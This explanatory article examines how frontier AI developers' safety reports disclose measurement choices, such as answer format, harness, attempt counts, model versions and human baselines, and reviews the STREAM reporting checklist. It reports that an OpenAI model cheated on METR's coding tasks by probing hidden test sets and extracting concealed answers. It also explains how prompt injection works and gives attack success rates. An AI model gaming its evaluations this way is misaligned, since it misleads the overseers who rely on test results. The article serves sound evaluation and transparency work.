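# What frontier AI developers' safety reports disclose about how they measure, and which metrics they choose

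## What are frontier AI safety reports, and what is a measurement choice?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for unsafe behaviour. A safety report is any document in which a developer publishes a model's results on these tests. The developer usually writes the report itself, often about tests its own staff ran, and cites the results to explain why it considers the model safe enough to release.

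Those results depend on how the developer measured. Two teams can ask the same model the same questions and get different scores because one let the model search the web or counted the best of several tries. A measurement choice is any decision about how to build, run, score or summarise a test that can change the reported result.

### The documents

The model card came first. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model attach a one- or two-page record naming its builders, its intended uses and the uses to avoid, and giving test results along with the data and metrics behind them. The paper called for breaking down those results by groups of people, because commercial face-recognition systems had made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and the errors had come to light only after the products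 were in use. Its worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. The intended readers included engineers choosing a component, policymakers and people affected by a model's mistakes.

A model card for a smile detector can fit on a page or two. A general-purpose model will attempt almost any task, including harmful ones, and the original model card template made little provision for that. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, notes that the template has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Developers kept the name "model card" and added new material to the documents.

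A system card describes a whole product: the model and the filters, tools and rules of use around it. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA traced the idea to a 2022 post by Meta staff, who argued that a card for one model gives an incomplete picture because several models often work together. OpenAI similarly told the agency that a system's effects depend partly on access controls and monitoring for abuse. In practice, the system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish contain much the same kind of material as Google's model cards.

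Developers usually publish a model's card when they release the model. Anthropic, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), proposed making this a requirement, with an update whenever the developer substantially revises the model. Cards can also change after launch. Google first published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists an update on 27 June. OpenAI sometimes publishes only a supplement. Its *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) refers readers to the earlier GPT-5 card for most of the safety measures. Anyone tracing a number may therefore need to work out which document contains it, and in which version.

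A risk report is more of an argument, in which the developer uses test results and evidence about its safeguards to support its view of how much danger remains. The main readers are people who have to judge that conclusion, such as regulators and outside researchers, and the developer doesn't have to publish the report at a launch. Google planned a similar split in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), where it promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences".

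A safety framework is a company policy that the developer writes in advance and applies to one model after another. Its central element is the threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of them (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). OpenAI, for instance, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

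The framework gives a test result consequences. In its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached High in any of the three categories OpenAI tracks. People made that determination after looking at a set of scores, which is one reason it matters how the scores were produced.

### From voluntary promises to late reports

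Safety reporting rests largely on developers' promises. In July 2023, several companies agreed to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), whose commitments include publishing reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include safety evaluations, and dangerous-capability results as far as the company could responsibly disclose them. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, and they set no deadline.

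The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that Britain encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its summit of November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including firms from China and the Middle East, had agreed to common commitments. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds and be open about how it applied them. Companies could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they would still share these details with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

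Two releases in spring 2025 raised doubts about these promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), a spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still none. A six-page card appeared on 16 April. The next day, Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted a governance expert who called it "meager". Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that the delay had become a political issue in Britain by August. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, explaining that the model "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report carried by AllSides (2025).

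Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes the argument that the White House commitments never required a card on launch day. The commitments' narrow scope also lends some support to OpenAI's answer about GPT-4.1. It supports Google less, because Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as beating competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Whether or not Google broke its promise, the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks before any account of its safety test results was published.

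California has since required large developers by law to publish a safety framework, and cards now accompany a wider range of products. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published in July, covers two voice models and starts with a numbered list of what the company considers the most important things to know about its safety work for the launch.

### What a reader must know about "44%"

Take an invented result: "the model scored 44% on a virology test". On its own the sentence supports almost no conclusion about danger.

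The reader needs to know what the questions were and how many there were. If there were 50, a score of 44% means the model got 22 right. If we treat those 50 as a random sample of all the questions that could have been asked, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions) runs from about 30% to 58%. With 500 questions and the same score, it narrows to about 40% to 48%. Chance variation in the model's answers from one run to the next adds to this uncertainty.

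The answer format also affects what a score means. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows a quarter of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 44%. If the model has to write out its answers, guessing helps very little, so a score of 44% reflects much more knowledge. Developers sometimes change the format of a published test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives the example of OpenAI turning ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test, into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well improve the test, but outsiders can't compare the score with earlier ones unless OpenAI documents it.

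One measurement choice is which version of the model to test. A developer may have tested an earlier snapshot that was weaker than the one it released. Safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, also affect the score. If a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 44 correctly, it scores 44% overall but 63% on the questions it attempted, and someone who bypasses the refusals would get accuracy closer to 63%. Removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues point to two tests in an OpenAI card where the version with safeguards did better, possibly because the retraining that removes refusals can damage other abilities.

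Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Testers do much of this through the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A low score can come from a weak model or from testers who didn't try very hard, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

The number of attempts a model gets can change what its score means. If the developer gave the model five tries at each question and counted a question as solved when any try succeeded, 44% corresponds to a success rate of only about 11% per try (assuming equally hard questions and independent tries). Both ways of counting are valid. McCaslin and colleagues observe that an average describes typical behaviour, while a maximum may matter more where a single dangerous answer could do serious harm.

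Written answers also need a grader, which can be a person, program or model, to decide whether an answer counts as correct or a behaviour as unsafe. A strict grader might reject a right answer for using different units. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research in which language-model graders favoured answers from models of their own family.

The last choice is whom to compare the model's 44% with. A human baseline is the score of a described group of people on the same test. A 44% score is worrying if practising virologists average 30%, but much less so if biology undergraduates average 60%. The word "expert" can cover people with very different levels of knowledge. A comparison can also mislead when the people answered only the questions in their own speciality while the model answered all of them.

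The measurement basis is the full set of these choices behind a reported number, stated so that a reader can interpret the number. Even when the measurement basis is complete, evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) can make the model's behaviour in the test unrepresentative.

If the developer puts the 44% in the summary, launch post or main table of a release, it is a headline metric, and the developer can pick a different one next time. A critical indicator is one of a few measures that bear directly on a safety decision and that every report must include and define in the same way.

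### A good test, a full report and an outside check

Arguments about safety reports often mix up three separate questions: whether the test was good, whether the developer reported it fully, and whether anyone outside the company checked it. A developer might fully report a bad test, for example by publishing every detail of a virology test, including details that reveal a third of the answer key is wrong. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that their checklist covers only reporting, and that a report can satisfy it even if the tests are highly flawed. A developer might also run a careful test but sum it up in one line, leaving readers unable to tell it from a careless one.

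Transformer quotes an independent analysis of the biological tests for o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. The analyst praised OpenAI for sharing the tests at all, but concluded that the multiple-choice questions could not establish whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could establish it either. The analyst could find this weakness because OpenAI had disclosed details of its testing rather than only its verdict.

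Outside checking is a further step, because a complete and plausible description can still be false. Volkswagen, for example, published emissions figures for its diesel cars after manipulating the tests. An AI company's report could be wrong without any such manipulation, through a dropped run or a copying error. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted by Transformer, complained that the companies both do "the homework and grade the homework". Outsiders cannot always repeat a test from its description, since, as McCaslin and colleagues note, it may involve private versions of the model or private questions.

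One partial remedy for withheld details is an attestation, a signed statement in which an outside body confirms that it has seen the details and gives its conclusions. Its value depends on what the body saw, and an attestation based only on reading the hidden questions is much weaker than one based on rerunning the test.

### Why publish, and why hold back

The most immediate reason for disclosure is that outsiders catch mistakes. OpenAI's own tests missed that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, and Transformer suggests that outside experts might have spotted it. That is a guess, but the o1-preview analysis is evidence that outsiders do find problems. Disclosure also gives other people time to prepare. Biosecurity officials, for example, would want to know that a model can help novices before novices find out. McCaslin and colleagues add that good documentation protects against both too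 much caution and too little, and that it matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer often cannot recall. Anthropic argued in 2025 that published system cards could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted.

Developers also have real reasons to withhold details. Publishing a virology question with a model answer, or the prompts that got around the safeguards, might teach someone how to do harm. Test questions lose their value once they leak, because later models may train on them and then answer from memory. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Mitchell and colleagues conceded from the start that a model card should not force a firm to reveal proprietary training techniques, and NTIA noted that OpenAI had declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware or training method. Finally, safety teams often write these reports under intense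 pressure to meet a launch date, and every extra detail takes time to compile and check.

The danger of spreading hazardous knowledge justifies redacting parts of a question, but a developer can still publish a redacted example, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend. Trade secrecy is most defensible for the finer details of elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues also wrote sample entries for their own checklist and found that many took only a few sentences, which weakens the argument that reporting takes too much time, although their tests were invented and they had no launch to meet. In the imaginary 44% example, a developer could reasonably withhold the virology questions. It would be much harder to justify leaving out that there were 50 questions, that the model had five tries at each, or who marked the answers.

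## How much can a measurement choice change a reported result?

The 44% on the virology test was hypothetical, but developers and outside testers have published many real scores for the same model measured in two or more ways. Sometimes the choice of measurement raises or lowers every score but leaves the same model ahead and wouldn't change any decision. Readers who know about the choice can allow for that kind of shift. In other cases, the choice reverses a ranking or makes an improvement disappear, which is more serious because the developer may already have acted on the original conclusion.

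### One right answer, or all of them

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, measures how well a model can troubleshoot problems in laboratory protocols. It has two formats. In the easier one, the model picks the single correct answer from a list, and in the harder one, it has to pick every correct answer. With five options, a random guess is right one time in five in the easier format but only one time in 31 in the harder one, because five options can form 31 non-empty sets and only one of those is correct.

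In April 2025, OpenAI tested o3 in the easier format and reported a score of 59%, the same as for its predecessor, o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares these scores with SecureBio's own results in the harder format, which were 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. A reader with only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting, but o3 got about a quarter more questions right in SecureBio's results.

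Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between strong models. That's plausible, but saturation at 59% would be unusual, because it would mean that most of the remaining questions were faulty or too hard for both models. The format also wasn't the only difference, since OpenAI had used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions, and SecureBio ran its own tests, possibly with different prompts. The format probably explains a good part of the discrepancy, but four results aren't enough to determine how much.

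The drop from 59% to 44% changes only the level of the score, while the nine-point gap between the models changes a conclusion, at least about progress. It is much less clear whether that gap would have changed the risk verdict, because OpenAI based its verdict that o3 fell short of the High threshold on a whole set of results. SecureBio also published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times.

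### What to do with a model that cheats

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete in 50% of attempts. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn what was in a hidden test set. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

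METR then had to decide how to score those runs, and it published the result of all three options:

| How METR treated cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been available. Counting it as success credits the model with long software projects that it never did. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row extends to 11,400 hours,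 or more than five years of full-time work.

The scoring rule changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer notes that a result of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A result of 270 hours would look like an enormous advance. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement, and said that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

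METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other evidence, namely the long-term trend in AI capabilities and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If the time horizon had been the only evidence, the choice of scoring rule could have determined METR's conclusion.

### Same model, same games, two harnesses

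ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with human players. The games test general ability rather than danger, but they show how much the choice of harness can change a score. ARC Prize, the foundation behind them, tested one model with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

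The harnesses differ in what they preserve between requests. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, and it uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing those two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

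ARC Prize also varied Astra's reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about three with the Provider Adapter. Because the effect depends on the harness, a reader can't adjust for reasoning effort by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the 62.7% run, which cost about $26,000.

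ARC Prize defends both harnesses by saying they serve different purposes. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes it the fairer way to compare models. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it, which usually matters more for a safety decision. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so people who want to misuse a model will have them too. A developer that tested for dangerous abilities with a harness that lacked these memory features could badly underestimate the abilities of the product it was about to release.

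Mixing the two harnesses in one comparison is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed 99.9% for Astra in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentioned in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra still leads, but by about 55 points rather than 92. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark is true only with OpenAI's own harness.

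### How many tries the attacker gets

Developers often report how well a model resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent obey them. The number of attempts the attacker gets can affect the result more than anything else about the test.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The attacker needs only one success, so the probability of at least one is

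1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With a hundred attempts, it is about 87%. A developer could accurately report either that the model resists 98% of attacks or that an attacker who makes a hundred attempts will usually succeed.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. In practice, some situations are much easier to attack than others, which makes the formula overestimate the success rate over repeated attempts. In an extreme case, where attacks always succeed in 2% of situations and never in the other 98%, the success rate is 2% after one attempt and still 2% after a hundred. An attacker who learns from failed attempts has the opposite effect, raising the true success rate.

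Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has figures that can be checked against the formula. They come from a benchmark of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, built with the security firm Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. The last column below is the formula applied to the one-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Formula's prediction for 15 |
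|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

All three measured rates are below the prediction, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The gap can become very large as the number of attempts grows. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred. It is therefore useful for showing that single-attempt figures can understate the risk from repeated attacks, but it can't replace testing at higher counts.

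The number of attempts allowed also affects scores on tests of ability. SRE-Bench asks a model to work out what a piece of software does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reported that Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, the second figure would be about 96%. Presumably many of the remaining tasks are beyond Sol's ability. Astra's score rose from 88.0% to 99.2%. Its lead over Sol is about 32 points on one attempt and 31 within four, so in this case allowing more attempts raises both scores but barely changes the gap between them.

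Attack success rates can differ greatly depending on whether they are counted per attempt or per scenario. To test attacks on coding agents, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and published both rates. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third. Anthropic points out that real attackers face a harder task, because they can't practise on the exact target and repeated attempts may expose them. That is a fair reason not to treat the per-scenario rate as a forecast, but it doesn't make 0.56% the better summary for a company whose agents read thousands of untrusted documents.

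Sometimes one of the two rates improves while the other worsens when a developer adds a safeguard. When Anthropic switched on its probes, filters that inspect material before the model acts on it, the share of successful attempts against Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Chance probably explains most of this divergence, but a developer that reported only one measure would have left out the opposite change in the other.

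Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's average success rates for indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol is the weakest of the three by these figures, but the strongest in Anthropic's figures for 15 attempts, at 20.0% against 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The number of attempts explains why Anthropic's figures are so much higher, but it is unlikely to explain the reversed order on its own. The two companies used different attacks, and OpenAI's figures come from an August update to its card, after Anthropic had published.

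Developers also change the number of attempts they report over time. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic still showed results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an older benchmark, which it said its models had nearly maxed out. On the replacement benchmark, it reports results for up to 15 attempts. Anthropic said the new benchmark gives more information at low attempt counts, which seems a sensible reason for the change. But readers can't treat the difference between the 63% for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 as progress.

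### Thirty-three questions

Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of bioweapons knowledge, which Reed and colleagues note had 33 questions. A model that answered 23 of them correctly would score 70%. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n questions is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is 8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 16 points, so the score would be compatible with a true success rate from about 54% to 85%.

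If the developer had decided in advance that 80% would be alarming, it couldn't tell from this score whether the model had reached that level. Comparing models is harder, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose an earlier model got 19 right, or 58%. The newer model looks 12 points better, but the margin of error on the difference is about 23 points if we treat the two results as separate samples. Comparing the models question by question may narrow that somewhat. To cut the margin on a single score from 16 points to 8, the developer would need four times as many questions.

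Repeating the same scenarios doesn't make up for having few of them. Anthropic's coding test involved 8,000 attempts per configuration but only 40 scenarios. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of them, or 33%, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. They succeeded against Mythos 5 in 8, or 20%, which is inside that range, so this measure doesn't reliably show which model is more robust.

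Anthropic did address sampling noise in one case. In a test of agents that operate a computer screen, the attack success rate for Opus 5 without extended thinking rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when the probes were on. Anthropic explained that this was one extra success in 2,800 attempts and couldn't be distinguished from noise. Sampling error doesn't raise or lower scores on average, but it limits how much anyone can conclude from them.

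### A near-final model

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and its system card lists two versions of the model (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI tested the released version for disallowed content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). It ran the tests for dangerous capabilities, and the outside red teaming, on a "near-final" version. OpenAI said the earlier results still applied because the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats, and the underlying base model was the same.

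Readers noticed that o1 often scored worse in the system card than o1-preview, the model it was replacing. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi quoted an OpenAI employee who said that the released model should be better than the version behind some of the scores, and that the earlier version didn't follow instructions as well. Thezvi concluded that almost none of the card described the released o1. OpenAI's list of versions contradicts this for the disallowed-content and jailbreak tests, but the complaint is correct for the dangerous-capability tests, which were meant to establish whether the model was safe to release.

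Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the decision in a CNBC interview carried by NBC Los Angeles in May 2025. He said the late changes were too minor to cause a significant jump in intelligence or reasoning and did not require new tests. He acknowledged that OpenAI had missed a chance to explain the difference more clearly.

Heidecke may well be right about intelligence, but that doesn't quite answer the objection, because the late changes could have raised the model's scores without making it more intelligent. They improved how well it followed instructions and formats, and a model can fail a test by using a tool incorrectly or giving its answer in the wrong form. This explanation would also fit the odd results compared with o1-preview.

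The card doesn't show how large the effect was, because OpenAI gave no dangerous-capability scores for the released version. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could deploy a model rated "medium" or below, and thezvi reports that o1 was rated medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI could therefore still have released o1 if a low rating should have been medium, but not if a medium rating should have been high. A small improvement in following instructions seems unlikely to have raised a rating from medium to high. For o3-mini, a later model, OpenAI ran most tests on the final version and identified in the card the few results that came from a near-final one.

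### With and without safeguards

For its browser test, Anthropic hid attacks in 129 environments and allowed ten attempts in each. The first column shows results for the model alone, and the second shows results with "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards for this product.

| Model, with extended thinking | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
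|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |

Mythos 5 is about eight times as vulnerable as Opus 5 without safeguards, but the two are indistinguishable with them. Someone deciding whether to use the product should care mostly about the results with safeguards, since Anthropic always runs it with some safeguards. The results without them are needed to judge what happens if an attacker gets around the filters. Even if an attacker fails in all 129 environments, the true share of vulnerable environments could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

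Safeguards don't always make so much difference. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that attacks on an agent using a graphical interface had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt without safeguards. With safeguards, the rate was substantially lower, at 57.1%, but still more than half.

Tests with safeguards on can be almost useless for measuring what a model is able to do. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a covert political influence campaign on simulated social media. A "helpful-only" version, which had less training to refuse harmful requests, earned median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32 in two scenarios, while the fully trained version refused to take part. OpenAI similarly tested Astra's hacking ability without production safeguards. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known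 software flaws into working attacks. The version OpenAI released to the public refuses to write such attacks.

### Compared with whom?

The cases so far involved changes to the test or the model, but a developer can also change what readers conclude without changing any scores.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemistry and biology tests with those of earlier Gemini models. The chart showed that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, which other researchers had already published, to the same chart. The expanded chart showed Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

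The redrawn chart offers little basis for ruling out a serious risk, as one naturally might if the model had scored below expert level. It doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, since answering test questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it. One of the six comparisons also favors Gemini. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts had to find every correct answer, while Gemini had only to pick one, so the experts would presumably have scored higher on Gemini's version. Reed and colleagues disclose this difference under their chart.

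"Human performance" can also mean several things on a single test. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI, working from ARC Prize's logs of human play, estimated that the average tester scored 48%. The two figures are compatible because a game counts as solvable even if many individuals fail at it, and because the score also penalises unnecessary moves. But GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% looks much better next to 48% than next to 100%, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the lower figure. For its efficiency comparison, ARC Prize used the median number of moves among only the people who finished each level. Astra, with the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels. The people who gave up would probably have needed more moves, so leaving them out most likely made the comparison harder for Astra.

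## What do developers' reports disclose about their methods?

In several of the cases above, the developer disclosed its measurement choice. In others, outsiders had to rerun the test or look up the missing comparison. Researchers have used checklists to assess how much detail developers' reports contain. The most thorough one for dangerous-capability tests is STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues.

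### What STREAM asks for

STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It leaves out red teaming and studies of human uplift, which is how much better people do at a task when a model helps them. It has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat the test is about, the scores that would be alarming or reassuring, and a sample question with an answer |
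| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, how the grading rules came about, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and how testers drew out the model's best performance |
| Performance | 3 | Averages or maximums, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
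| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, expected near-term progress, the time staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. Three apply when people grade the answers, and three others when a model does. Three apply when the developer used a human baseline, and two when it didn't. A developer can address the interpretation criteria once for the whole report.

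Each criterion has a minimum and a standard for full credit. For the number of questions, a developer meets the minimum by saying how many the model answered. If those questions came from a longer test, full credit also requires the developer to give the length of the original and explain how it chose the subset. The same model would score lower if the developer kept only the hardest questions, and readers couldn't tell why from the score alone.

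The criterion on alarming and reassuring scores requires the developer, at minimum, to say whether a result could count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, the developer has to name the score ranges and say whether it set them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting, because science undergraduates score 60% on the same multiple-choice questions. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and would lead to further testing.

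Two of STREAM's rules affect how to read the results. A detail counts only if it appears in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline published only in the paper that introduced the test. A developer loses no credit for withholding sensitive details if it confirms that it gave them to an independent body, and the body provides an attestation.

McCaslin and colleagues also tried to make the checklist hard to satisfy with vague answers. For example, they asked about the field experience of the people who wrote the test questions, rather than whether a report describes how the test was developed. They also reworded criteria based on feedback from five people who tried out a late draft on two reports.

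### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues published an assessment of three reports from that spring: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For most tests, two analysts separately assessed every criterion, noted the passages that supported their judgment and wrote a short rationale. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and by majority vote in a few cases. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report because time was short, but all three authors discussed it afterwards. They sent the results to each company's safety team, invited objections and considered them before finalising the scores.

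All three authors had helped write STREAM, so they were judging companies by their own idea of good reporting. They accept that reasonable people applying the same rubric could disagree with some of their scores. They published their rationales for the scores alongside the paper, so readers can at least see where they might disagree.

The developers fully met eight of the 23 criteria in at least one test, partly met another eight, and did not meet the other seven in any test. The combined total of 16 takes the best result on each criterion from any test in any report, and individual tests generally did much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, its test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

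Three of the seven criteria that no developer met are important, and the first is providing a sample question. Anthropic's private 33-question test covered biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but without a sample question readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan. A high score would be much more worrying if the model had to work out a plan.

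None of the reports gave full details of elicitation either. OpenAI acknowledged in its o3 report that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", but outsiders can't estimate how far the model's true ability might exceed that bound without knowing the prompts, tools and computing time used.

The third gap concerns which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, which is more than most developers did, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to also explain how it would combine the results. Suppose a model exceeds the threshold on three tests out of six. If the developer hasn't said in advance what that would mean, it can call the model safe by emphasising the other three. Readers can't tell whether it would have reached the same conclusion if the model had exceeded the threshold on four or five.

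Some omissions are harder to explain because another developer had published the same kind of detail about a version of the same test. All three companies used the Virology Capabilities Test. The previous section compared its two answer formats.

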